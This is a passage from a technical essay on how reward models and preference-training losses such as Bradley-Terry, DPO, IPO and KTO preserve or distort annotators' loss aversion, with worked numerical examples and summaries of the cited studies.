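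The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by roughly 6.6 points. This part of the study measures inconsistency differently, by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary within random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who applied a steady standard but paid more attention to how detailed a request was than to its theme would look inconsistent by this measure.

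None of this measures loss aversion, because people rated single items, nobody varied a reference point, and the data don't show what would count as a gain or a loss. A shifting reference point could be one cause of the inconsistency, as a prompt may seem mild after a horrifying one, but so could carelessness or a new reading of the question. Still, the study makes a fixed reference point for each annotator look doubtful. Li and colleagues even gave everyone the same two anchors, a question about the weather for 0 and one about child trafficking for 100, and their annotators still disagreed widely about the prompts in between.

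### Scores with a spread

One possible remedy is to give each response a distribution of scores. In the simpler version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability that the first response wins is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large standard deviation suggests that something missing from the input affects how people value the response.

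They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without giving the model the criterion used for each pair. The share of variation that the responses could explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of a set of prompts designed to get around safety training. This fell to 13.4% with a second version of the method, which outputs probabilities for a range of possible scores, when they ranked responses by a very low percentile of those scores. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

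This is fairly strong evidence that the method can detect a large hidden difference. It is weaker evidence of what the difference is, because varied tastes, mixed instructions and hidden reference points could all widen the spread. The spread also doesn't show who prefers what. In the opening example, A and B each have value 0 for half the annotators and −2.5 for the other half, so their distributions are identical, just as they would be for two copies of A. Neither distribution shows the important fact that A is worth more to exactly the people who value B less.

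Treating the two scores as independent can make even an easy prediction wrong. Suppose someone adds an error to A that lowers its value by 1 for every annotator. Each annotator then prefers the original with probability 0.731. A model that had both distributions right but drew the two values independently would sometimes compare one annotator's value for the original with another's value for the flawed copy, and would predict only 0.654. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a newer model whose distributions can have several peaks, and offers this as a way to capture disagreement among annotators. That model also treats the two scores as independent, so the peaks could represent two groups of annotators without recording that each annotator belongs to the same group for both responses.

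### A score for each annotator

Models that learn about individual annotators can keep that link. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a network to predict the next choice of one type of person from that type's earlier choices. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) conditions a reward model on example choices that share a criterion, and estimates how uncertain the model's prediction is. Neither method was designed for reference points, but earlier choices can reveal a reference point.

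The right comparisons quickly reveal a person's reference point. If both reference points are equally common, someone who chooses A over B in the opening example is 12 times as likely to have the reference point at A as at B. A second such choice raises the odds to 148 to 1. Pairs in which both answers fall short of what buyers and mechanics expect don't help, because each group gains 2.25 from an extra point and their choices look the same. Demographic information is probably a poor substitute for past choices. In PluriHarms, the annotators' backgrounds and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, rising to 7% with combinations of traits. However, Li and colleagues did find that personalized models predicted ratings better.

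The network also has to be able to represent a kink whose location varies from person to person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* first subtracts the features of one response from those of the other. If the number of correct points is a feature, the difference between four and five is the same as the difference between five and six, and no personal weighting can recover the kink. The features would have to include something like the shortfall from each possible expectation, so that the network could weight the shortfall from three points for a buyer and from eight for a mechanic.

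An annotator's past choices help only if the reference point carries over to the next prompt. A mechanic's high standards for answers about cars probably do carry over, but an expectation formed by the last few answers may be gone within the hour. The inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues report suggests that such short-lived standards could be common. For these standards, a record of what the annotator saw just before the comparison would be more useful than a long history of choices.

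The developer must also decide whose reference point to use when training the language model. If a user has said what they expect, or their earlier choices are available, the developer can use that user's own reference point. For an unknown user, the developer must again average over possible reference points, and ranking answers by their mean value may put a different answer first than ranking them by how often they are chosen.

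## What fitting does to the asymmetry

Suppose the used-car prompt asks for five correct points, every annotator judges by that number, and their values follow the kinked curve exactly. In this most favourable case, there is no blurring from averaging over hidden reference points, and a Bradley-Terry score can match the annotators' choices perfectly. The fitted score may still show a different asymmetry, because labels contain errors, some gaps are hard to measure, and developers stop, penalize or modify the training for other reasons. The apparent λ is the ratio of the fitted gap for a missing point to the fitted gap for an extra point, and it equals 2.25 in a perfect fit.

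### Flipped labels

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe annotation in two stages. The annotator first forms a preference that follows the Bradley-Terry model, and then something external, such as a distraction or deliberate tampering, reverses some of the recorded labels. If p is the true probability that the first response wins and ε is the chance of a flip, the recorded probability is

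(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

With ε = 0.1, the running example changes as follows.

| Correct points in the two answers | True probability | Recorded probability | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six and five | 0.731 | 0.685 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Five and four | 0.905 | 0.824 | 2.25 | 1.54 |
| Seven and five | 0.881 | 0.805 | 2 | 1.42 |
| Five and three | 0.989 | 0.891 | 4.5 | 2.10 |

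A model fitted to one-point gaps has an apparent λ of 1.54/0.78, or 1.99. With two-point gaps, it falls to 2.10/1.42, or 1.49. The flips limit the recorded win probability to 90%, a log-odds of 2.20, even for an answer that should always win. Larger log-odds are closer to this limit, so the flips reduce them more, and loss aversion makes the log-odds larger below the reference point.

The log-odds are also no longer additive. The log-odds for the two one-point steps now sum to 2.32, but those for six points against four are only 1.90, so no Bradley-Terry score fits all three comparisons.

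If annotators only found the answers harder to tell apart, so that every log-odds halved, the apparent λ would still be 2.25. The distortion comes from errors that are as common in easy comparisons as in hard ones, such as accidental clicks on the wrong button.

Label smoothing, a common precaution against such errors, has the same effect as the errors themselves. The developer tells the training loss to treat every label as wrong with probability ε:

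−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d),

where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The best fit sets the predicted probability to (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), exactly the formula for flipped labels. Smoothing clean labels by 10% therefore gives an apparent λ of 1.99 for one-point gaps. If 10% of the labels were flipped already, smoothing them by another 10% lowers it to 1.88. It may well stop a network from becoming overconfident about individual labels, but it doesn't restore the kink.

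To restore the asymmetry, a developer has to account for flipped labels in the model's prediction instead of in its target. Xu and colleagues replace the usual training loss with −log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)), where p is the model's prediction. If ε is 0.1, the model can match a recorded 0.685 only by predicting 0.731, which restores the original gap of 1. They also let ε differ from pair to pair, and estimate it from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is and how far apart the model's scores are. This matters because uneven flipping can also exaggerate λ. If annotators mislabel 15% of the pairs above the reference point but only 5% of those below, the apparent λ for one-point gaps rises to 2.76.

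The correction depends on a good estimate of ε. A recorded probability of 0.685 is consistent with a true probability of 0.731 and 10% of labels flipped, or with a true probability of 0.685 and no flips. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss gives the same best fit as clean data would if the flip probabilities are right, and that their estimate of the flip probabilities converges if the preference predictions are right. Neither result shows that flip probabilities and preferences can be learned together from scratch.

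Their experiments give some evidence that their loss can recover the correct order of answers from noisy labels. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. After they flipped 40% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset, a small model trained with their loss ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, against 51.9% for ordinary DPO. However, the flips followed a pattern in features of the text, which their method could learn. They did not test whether the gaps between scores were the right size.

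### Saturation

Even without any errors, some gaps are much harder to measure than others. Shen and colleagues use Fisher information to decide which pairs annotators should label. For a score that is linear in its features, each comparison contributes information equal to the squared difference in features multiplied by p(1 − p). The second factor falls from 0.197 at log-odds of 1 to 0.086 at 2.25 and 0.011 at 4.5, because the annotator's choice in a lopsided pair is nearly certain in advance. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a novice, which reveals little about how good either of them is.

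When the slope is measured in value per correct point, the difference in features is the number of points between the two answers. The table shows what can be learned from comparisons on each side of the reference point, with standard errors for 1,000 judgements.

| Gap between the answers | Information on the gain slope | Information on the loss slope | Standard error, gain slope of 1 | Standard error, loss slope of 2.25 |
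|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 0.197 | 0.086 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Two points | 0.420 | 0.043 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Three points | 0.407 | 0.011 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The steeper slope always has the larger error, which grows as the gaps widen. But as a share of the slope, the error is slightly smaller on the loss side at a one-point gap (4.8% against 7.1%) and larger only from two points on. To measure λ, a developer would do best with one-point gaps below the reference point and two-point gaps above it, because both give log-odds close to 2.4, where a comparison yields the most precise estimate of a slope relative to its size.

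A small sample can make it impossible to estimate the loss slope. When annotators compare five points with three, the worse answer wins about once in 91 judgements, so the chance that it never wins in 50 judgements is about 58%. If it never wins, a larger loss slope always fits the data better. No finite slope fits best, and the fitted value depends on when training stopped.

When the goal is an accurate reward model, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend pairs with large gaps rather than moderate ones. They train a preliminary reward model, score every pair with it and discard the pairs with the smallest gaps. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original label on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but on fewer than half in the fifth with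 the smallest. Reward models trained on the filtered data were more accurate. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, offer some theoretical support, since their guarantee for picking the best response improves when annotators clearly prefer it to the alternatives.

These recommendations are compatible, because a clear preference is good evidence of which response is better but poor evidence of how much better it is. A filter chosen for ranking can still remove the pairs needed to estimate the kink. In the running example, discarding every pair with a gap below 2.5 would remove all the one-point losses, leaving only pairs with a log-odds of 4.5 or more to measure the loss slope.

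### Penalties and early stopping

Developers often add a penalty on large weights or large scores so that a network doesn't fit noise in the data. The penalty shrinks the loss slope proportionally more than the gain slope. Suppose it is 0.025 times the square of each slope, per comparison, and all gaps are one point. The gain slope then falls from 1 to 0.80 and the loss slope from 2.25 to 1.56, for an apparent λ of 1.94. The loss slope shrinks more because the choice probability changes little when the slope is already steep, so reducing the slope worsens the fit only slightly. The penalty matters less with more data, provided that the developer doesn't increase it in proportion to the number of comparisons.

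Stopping early has a similar effect. Suppose all scores start equal and the model learns each gap separately. The initial gradient on each gap is proportional to the annotators' choice rate p minus one half. For one-point gaps, this difference is 0.231 for gains and 0.405 for losses, so the apparent λ starts at 1.75 and climbs towards 2.25. For two-point gaps, it starts at only 1.28. Near the end of training, the remaining error in each gap shrinks at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is less than half as fast for a one-point loss as for a one-point gain. The shape of the log-sigmoid loss determines how fast the gaps are learned, but with clean and plentiful data it does not change their final sizes.

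There are good reasons to stop training early anyway. Xu and colleagues rely on the observation that networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize mislabelled examples, and they train for a single pass through the data. A developer who stops before memorization begins probably also stops before the loss slope reaches its full size. It is hard to say how much this matters in a real network, because changing one weight affects many gaps at once.

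### Answers that nobody sampled

A reward model can learn the loss slope only if its training data includes answers below the reference point. Suppose the language model that produced the answers always gives at least five correct points. The annotators then see only gains, and a straight line with a slope of 1 fits their choices perfectly. A network built from units that compute a maximum, like the one in the earlier formula, will often continue that line below five. On that line, a three-point answer scores −2, but its true value is −4.5.

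This becomes a problem when the reward model scores answers of a different quality from those in its data. Under the extrapolated score, the language model that always gives five-point answers and the one that gives seven- or three-point answers with equal probability both average 0, so training would not favor the reliable one. The reverse mistake happens if every answer in the data is below the reference point. The reward model then continues the slope of 2.25 upwards and gives a seven-point answer 4.5 instead of 2.

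More labels of the same kind would not help, because the missing slope has no effect on any choice in the data. Labels from other prompts might help. If users elsewhere in the dataset ask for eight points and get six or seven, the network could learn how much a shortfall lowers an answer's value and apply that to the used-car question. This would work only if the network represents answers by their distance from the request and missing points matter equally in both places. It seems safer to sample some weaker answers on purpose. They should be only slightly weaker than their competitors, since a comparison between three points and seven has a log-odds of 6.5, and its label would add almost no information.

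### What the convergence theorem assumes

The theorem by Sun and colleagues mentioned earlier, that a fitted score approaches the true one as comparisons accumulate, might seem to rule out lasting distortions. Its conditions show how far it helps:

- The true score is a sufficiently regular function of the embedding, in a sense that mathematicians call Hölder smoothness.
- Choice probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1.
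- The network's size grows suitably with the amount of data, and training gets close to the best possible fit.

Hölder smoothness has a degree, usually written β, which is unrelated to the β in the RLHF objective. Up to degree 1, the condition limits how much the score can change over a given distance. Higher degrees also require the slope to change gradually. A kinked score meets the condition only up to degree 1 because its slope jumps at the kink. The theorem still applies to such a score, but the convergence rate it guarantees is slower.

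Luo and colleagues prove a similar guarantee, in which the main term shrinks in proportion to N^(−β/(d+2β)) for N comparisons, an embedding with d dimensions and a score with smoothness β. With ten dimensions, halving that term takes 128 times as many comparisons if the score has smoothness 2, and 4,096 times as many if it has smoothness 1. Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice for either kind of score. It also has to hold for the hardest function of a given smoothness, and a score with a single kink, in a direction that the embedding represents clearly, should be far easier to learn.

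The condition on probabilities is a stronger reason to doubt the loss side. Sun and colleagues convert errors in probability into errors in score by dividing by p(1 − p), so the same error in probability allows an error in score about 2.3 times as large at a log-odds of 2.25 as at 1, and 18 times as large at 4.5. They conclude that developers should compare responses with fairly similar scores. Their result also holds only in "a large subset of the embedding space", so it is not guaranteed to hold in a region with little data.

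A nearly accurate score also doesn't guarantee an accurate λ. A curve that rounded off the corner between 4.5 and 5.5 correct points would differ from the true score by at most 0.16, but the largest error would be at exactly five points. That error would shrink the gap for a missing point to 2.09 and widen the gap for an extra point to 1.16, so λ would appear to be 1.81. For an attribute on a continuous scale, the slope at the reference point could stay wrong long after the scores had become nearly accurate.

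### Training losses that use the strength of a preference

The distortions so far are side effects, but some training losses change the relative sizes of gaps on purpose. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, coded as m = 1, 2 or 3. They compared the regular Bradley-Terry loss with two losses that use m. The margin loss, −log σ(d − m), pushes the chosen response to win by more than m. The scaled loss, −m log σ(d), counts each preference m times.

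These losses can move the apparent λ in either direction. The table assumes one-point gaps and unlimited data.

| Training loss | Gap for an extra point | Gap for a missing point | Apparent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 1.65 | 3.16 | 1.92 |
| Margin of 1 above the reference point, 2 below | 1.65 | 4.14 | 2.51 |
| Scaled, with the same weight whichever answer wins | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
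| Scaled, with double weight when the better answer wins | 1.69 | 2.94 | 1.74 |

A constant margin adds a similar amount to both gaps, which brings their ratio closer to one. A larger margin for losses can more than offset this. The scaled loss doesn't change either gap if a pair has the same weight whichever answer wins, because the weight then cancels. If annotators say "better" when they pick the more complete answer and only "slightly better" when they pick the less complete one, the first choice gets twice the weight of the second, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to every gap.

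When Wang and colleagues trained reward models from a general language model, accuracy on RewardBench was 91.5% with both the regular and margin losses and 92.7% with the scaled loss. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the regular, margin and scaled losses gave 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%. So information about preference strength probably helps a reward model rank responses. But RewardBench only checks which response in a pair scores higher, so a model with any λ could get every pair right. Wang and colleagues describe Bradley-Terry scores as uncalibrated, and their best model's scores on the benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

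Their data cleaning also affects the gaps. They excluded 10% of tasks because annotators disagreed too widely, and another 22% because the average preference rounded to zero. If three annotators judged each pair independently, keeping only unanimous pairs would triple every log-odds and leave λ at 2.25. Recording the majority's choice instead would raise the apparent λ for one-point gaps to 2.38. Their actual rule combines elements of both, so it probably distorts λ only slightly.

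In *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) use a loss that gives each pair its own factor τ, chosen during training without asking annotators how strong their preferences are. They prove that the best-fitting gap is τ times the log-odds, with a larger τ for clearer preferences. In one version, τ is proportional to how far the choice is from a coin toss, measured by entropy, unless it hits a lower limit. In the running example, this makes τ about 3.4 times as large for a missing point as for an extra one, and the apparent λ becomes 7.7. Someone who read the fitted score as a description of the annotators would greatly overestimate their loss aversion. Even annotators with no loss aversion would seem to value two extra points at far more than twice the value of one, because the comparison involving two points is clearer.

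In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) use a different kind of label, which records which of two preferences is stronger. They use the fitted gap of the weaker preference as a margin for the stronger one. They tested this with DPO on UltraFeedback, generating the labels from the dataset's numerical ratings. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger of a pair, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 80.0%. The model also got better at ordering the gaps, with the rank correlation between fitted and true gaps rising from 0.30 to 0.37, but it got worse at matching their sizes, with the Pearson correlation falling from 0.29 to 0.24. With randomly paired preferences, accuracy barely changed, at 71.1%, and both correlations rose to about 0.37.

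The labels could help measure loss aversion. An annotator who finds the step from four points to five more important than the step from five to seven, but less important than the step from five to eight, has a λ between 2 and 3. Unlike estimates from ordinary choices, this would work even if the annotator never made a mistake. But the margin loss pushes the stronger gap above the weaker one with no upper limit on the difference, so it doesn't use the labels to bound λ in this way.

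### Which uses of the score depend on the kink

Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the score. Picking the best of several finished answers uses only their order, so when the answers differ in a single attribute, the choice is the same whether λ is 2.25, 7.7 or 1.

The usual RLHF objective does use the gaps, through the factor exp(r/β) in the earlier formula. Suppose the starting model gives four, five or six correct points equally often, and β = 1. Training would change these shares as follows.

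| Score used in training | Four points | Five points | Six points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True kinked score | 2.8% | 26.2% | 71.1% |
| Score fitted with 10% of labels flipped | 6.3% | 29.5% | 64.2% |
| Straight line with a slope of 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |

With flipped labels, users would get an answer that falls short more than twice as often as the true score implies. A smaller β makes the kink less important. At β = 0.1, all three scores put more than 99.9% of the probability on six points, and training has almost the same effect as picking the best answer. But the gaps still matter if the language model can't control how good its answers are.

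Hong and colleagues have some evidence that gap sizes affect training. In a simulated task with a one-legged hopping robot, a reward model trained with their adaptive loss predicted preferences slightly less accurately than one trained with the regular loss (91.4% against 92.1%), but the robot trained on its scores achieved a higher return (1,692 against 1,325). Stretching the gaps seems to have made the score a better training signal. Developers have a reason not to insist on a faithful λ, because the score that best describes people's preferences may not be the easiest one to learn from.

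When answers differ in several attributes, the kink can also change their order. Suppose a user expects five correct points and a clarity rating of 2, and each correct point or unit of clarity is worth 1 before loss aversion. A complete answer that exactly meets these expectations has a value of 0. A clearer answer with four correct points and a clarity rating of 4 has a value of −2.25 + 2 = −0.25, so the user should prefer the complete answer. Without loss aversion, the clearer answer would have a value of −1 + 2 = 1 and be preferred. It would also be preferred with loss aversion if the user expected only three points, because its value would be 3 and the complete answer's would be 2.

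The user who expects five points prefers the clear answer if λ is below 2 and the other answer if λ is above 2, because the clear answer offers two more units of clarity but is missing one point. Several distortions are large enough to reverse the model's choice. Suppose developers fit the model to pairs that differ by one unit in a single attribute, and let it add up the results. With 10% of labels flipped, the apparent λ is 1.99, and the model wrongly scores the clear answer slightly higher. The penalty in the earlier example (1.94) and the constant margin of 1 (1.92) lead to the same mistake.

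Comparing the complete answer directly with the clear one would help preserve their order. Annotators prefer the complete answer 56% of the time, and flipping 10% of the labels at random reduces this only to 55%. Random flips don't reverse a majority if they affect fewer than half of the labels, so a dataset with many trade-offs between attributes preserves the order better than one whose pairs each differ in only one attribute.

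## Asymmetry in the training loss and asymmetry in the learned score

A training loss might make a learned score loss-averse even when the annotators are not. *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the KTO paper, argues that popular training objectives already contain biases such as loss aversion, and that this partly explains their success. The usual Bradley-Terry loss is asymmetric, but this does not normally make the fitted score asymmetric.

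### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues call the objectives they have in mind human-aware losses. The definition starts from an implied reward for each answer,

r(x, y) = l(y) · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)],

where π is the language model in training, π₀ is the starting model and l(y) is a positive scaling factor. The implied reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely. A loss is human-aware if it is a linear function of

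v(r(x, y) − E_Q[r(x′, y′)])

for some distribution Q and some function v. Q is the reference-point distribution. It describes the prompts and answers that a person supposedly treats as the baseline, and their average implied reward, E_Q, is the reference point. The value function v must never decrease, and it must be concave for gains, so that further gains never add value at an increasing rate.

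This definition does not require v to be steeper for losses than for gains, and a straight line would satisfy it. Ethayarajh and colleagues list loss aversion among the main features of a value function in prospect theory, but they do not include it in their formal conditions.

Their Theorem 3.5 states that two common methods, DPO and PPO-Clip, are human-aware. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the score described earlier, β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]. This works because the score differs from the true reward of an optimal language model only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives.

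To prove the theorem for DPO, let Q put all its probability on the rejected answer, set l(y) = β and let v be log σ. The value of the chosen answer is then log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), and the DPO loss is the negative of this value. DPO qualifies because log σ is increasing and concave.

The reference point in this proof is the rejected answer, regardless of what the annotator expected. A "loss" occurs when the model scores the chosen answer below the rejected one, so it is the model's error rather than the annotator's disappointment. If an annotator expects an answer to make five correct points, the proof treats a preference for seven points over six the same as a preference for four over three, even though the first pair is above the annotator's expectation and the second is below it.

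PPO-Clip is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far one update can move the language model. For a token that turned out better than expected, the objective is proportional to min(q, 1 + ε), where q is the token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the previous one. In terms of z = log q, this is min(e^z, 1 + ε). The published definition requires the value function to be concave for gains, but with the reference point at z = 0, this function curves upwards until it reaches the cap. In a revised proof, Ethayarajh and colleagues require only that the value function never decreases, which is a very weak condition and has no bearing on loss aversion.

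### The shape of the log-sigmoid loss

The asymmetry that DPO shares with ordinary reward modelling comes from the loss −log σ(d), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. At d = 0, the loss is 0.693. Increasing d from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.380, while decreasing it from 0 to −1 raises the loss by 0.620, 1.6 times as much. For changes of three units, the loss falls by 0.645 or rises by 2.355, a ratio of 3.7.

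For a move of 0.1 the ratio is only 1.05, because the slope is the same on both sides of zero. The curve bends gradually, so it lacks the kink that ties prospect theory's value function to a particular reference point. It also has the same shape for every dataset, whether the annotators are loss-averse, gain-seeking or choosing at random.

### Loss-neutral people still get loss-neutral scores

Suppose annotators value every correct point at 1, both below and above the five points they expect. They prefer six points to five 73.1% of the time. Each such choice contributes −log σ(d) to the training loss, where d is now the six-point answer's score minus the five-point answer's. Each opposite choice contributes the mirror image, −log σ(−d). If p is the share who prefer six points, the average loss is

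−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The slope of this average is σ(d) − p, which is zero only where σ(d) = p. For p = 0.731, this happens at a gap of d = 1, where the two choices' contributions to the slope cancel.

The same annotators prefer five points to four 73.1% of the time, so the best gap for a missing point is also 1. Because their log-odds add, a single score can give the best gap for every pair. With enough comparisons and complete training, a network that can represent this score will therefore learn a straight line with a slope of 1, so the apparent λ is 1 even though the training loss is asymmetric.

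The asymmetry in the loss does not carry over to the learned score under other training losses either. One is the squared loss of IPO, a variant of DPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives it as (d − 1)², with a target gap of 1. Another is 1 − σ(d), which is symmetric around d = 0. The table assumes one-point comparisons and unlimited data, with each gap fitted separately.

| Training loss | Fall for one unit the right way | Rise for one unit the wrong way | Apparent λ if the true λ is 1 | Apparent λ if the true λ is 2.25 |
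|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log σ(d) | 0.380 | 0.620 | 1 | 2.25 |
| (d − 1)² | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 1 − σ(d) | 0.231 | 0.231 | No finite gaps | No finite gaps |

The squared loss is the most asymmetric of the three, yet fitting with it underestimates loss aversion, because the score gap that minimizes it is 2p − 1, which can never exceed 1. The symmetric loss can't be used to estimate λ at all, because it keeps falling as the gap grows in the majority's favour, whether the majority is 73% or 90%. With the log-sigmoid loss, the bend in the curve makes fitting stop at the right gap.

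None of these losses can create loss aversion here, because each depends only on the score gap and the label. Two pairs with the same choice probability therefore get the same gap, whichever side of the reference point they are on. A margin that differs between pairs, like those described earlier, can change this because it adds information from outside the choices.

### When the shape does matter

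This argument assumes a flexible network, plenty of data and complete training. Real reward models fall short on all three, so the shape of the loss affects what they learn.

Limited capacity can even make loss-neutral annotators appear loss-averse. Suppose the network fits one slope below five correct points and another above. Below five, it counts correct points accurately. Above five, in one comparison out of 20, padding makes it count the answer with one more correct point as having three fewer. With the log-sigmoid loss, the best slope for gains then falls to 0.57 while the slope for losses stays at 1, so the apparent λ is 1.74.

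A squared error in the predicted probability, (1 − σ(d))², would give a slope of 0.83 and an apparent λ of only 1.20. The result depends on the loss because the gradient from a confidently misranked pair stays near its maximum under the log-sigmoid loss but shrinks toward zero under the squared error. Without the padding, both losses would recover a λ of 1. If the padding caused the network's errors below five points instead, the annotators would appear gain-seeking.

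When each pair has only one judgement, its observed choice rate is 0% or 100%. A network that can memorize the labels can then keep reducing the log-sigmoid loss by widening every score gap. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes IPO's squared loss, which is lowest at a gap of 1, to this tendency to overfit. The squared loss stops the gaps from growing without limit, but a memorizing network would give every pair the same gap, so a missing point would look no more important than an extra one.

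Stopping training early can also make loss-neutral annotators appear loss-averse if the data is unbalanced. If three quarters of the one-point comparisons are below the reference point and the network learns the score gaps above and below it separately, the gap below initially grows three times as fast as the gap above. The apparent λ starts at 3 and approaches 1 as training continues.

### Loss aversion as a training weight

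KTO, which learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, has explicit settings for loss aversion. Its loss is

λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a desirable answer

λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for an undesirable answer

where r is the log-ratio log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] and z₀ is the reference point. In theory z₀ measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same small batch, and replace any negative estimate with zero.

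*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes KTO's losses as asymmetric because they reflect loss aversion. That is true only if λ_U, the weight on undesirable answers, is larger than λ_D, the weight on desirable ones, and both are 1 by default. Even unequal weights don't produce a kink at the reference point z₀, because they depend on the answer's label and not on whether its implied reward is above or below z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future methods could vary the weight within each label.

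If the labels come from comparisons, the weights change how often an answer must win before training pushes it up. Suppose 65% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and KTO treats each chosen answer as desirable and each rejected one as undesirable. With equal weights and a fixed z₀, training pushes A up and B down. With λ_U = 2.25 and λ_D = 1, it pushes both down, because an answer now has to win more than 69% of the time to be pushed up. This could be a sensible way to train a cautious model, but it does not recover how much a missing point matters to anyone.

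Based on their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. They interpret this as evidence that greater sensitivity to gains than to losses works better, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They attribute the result to most benchmarks rewarding good answers more than they penalize bad ones, and they expect greater sensitivity to losses to work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output. If they are right, the best weight depends on the test and is weak evidence about the psychology of annotators.

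*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses similar weights to train agents for control tasks from segments of behaviour labelled safe or unsafe. The paper describes the weights as reflecting loss aversion, but calculates them from the number of segments of each kind and a ratio that the developer chooses, not from any measure of people's loss aversion.

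Ethayarajh and colleagues also think the value function for monetary gambles almost certainly doesn't describe how people judge text. They leave open which value functions and reference points would.

### Do these losses train better models?

Part of the 2024 evidence for human-aware losses is a comparison of four methods on Llama and Pythia models. DPO and a version of PPO qualified as human-aware, but SLiC and conditional fine-tuning did not. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the answers that ordinary fine-tuning would have used as targets. The human-aware methods won more often, but the difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. The comparison is weak evidence that the value function was responsible, because the four methods differ in many other ways.

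A model trained with KTO for one pass through the UltraFeedback dataset solved 53.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while one trained with DPO solved 40.0%. The KTO model did worse on TydiQA, a test of question answering, scoring 31.2 against the DPO model's 36.5. In a separate experiment, human judges compared answers from each method with reference answers 214 times. They preferred KTO's answer 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%.

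It is hard to attribute these gains to loss aversion, since KTO's default curve is not loss-averse. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced that curve with log σ, the one used in DPO, the GSM8K score fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. The score also fell to 47.0% when they weighted undesirable answers twice as heavily as desirable ones, and to 43.0% when they did the opposite.

A more plausible explanation is that KTO gives little weight to examples that look impossible to learn. If an answer's scaled implied reward is four units on the wrong side of the reference point, the gradient of KTO's loss with respect to that reward has a magnitude of 0.018, compared with 0.98 for the log-sigmoid loss on an equally wrong gap. Giving such examples little weight helps if they are mislabeled, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that it can also make the model miss complicated preferences.

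Later evidence suggests the choice of loss matters less than these results implied. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each. The average GSM8K score was 50.5% for KTO and 49.8% for DPO, well within the variation between runs. Replacing the log-sigmoid curve with a hinge, which is made of straight segments, gave 49.9%. No alternative was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. With 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 83.9% and KTO 80.2%.

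Li concludes that changing the loss function adds only about one percentage point. But the experiment could easily have missed a larger benefit, because even the 4.1-point advantage of ORPO, one of the alternatives, was not significant in the corrected test. The comparisons came from models' own attempts at mathematics problems, not from human annotators, so they are a poor test of whether a loss suits human preferences. The results do cast doubt on whether KTO's large advantage on GSM8K in 2024 was general.

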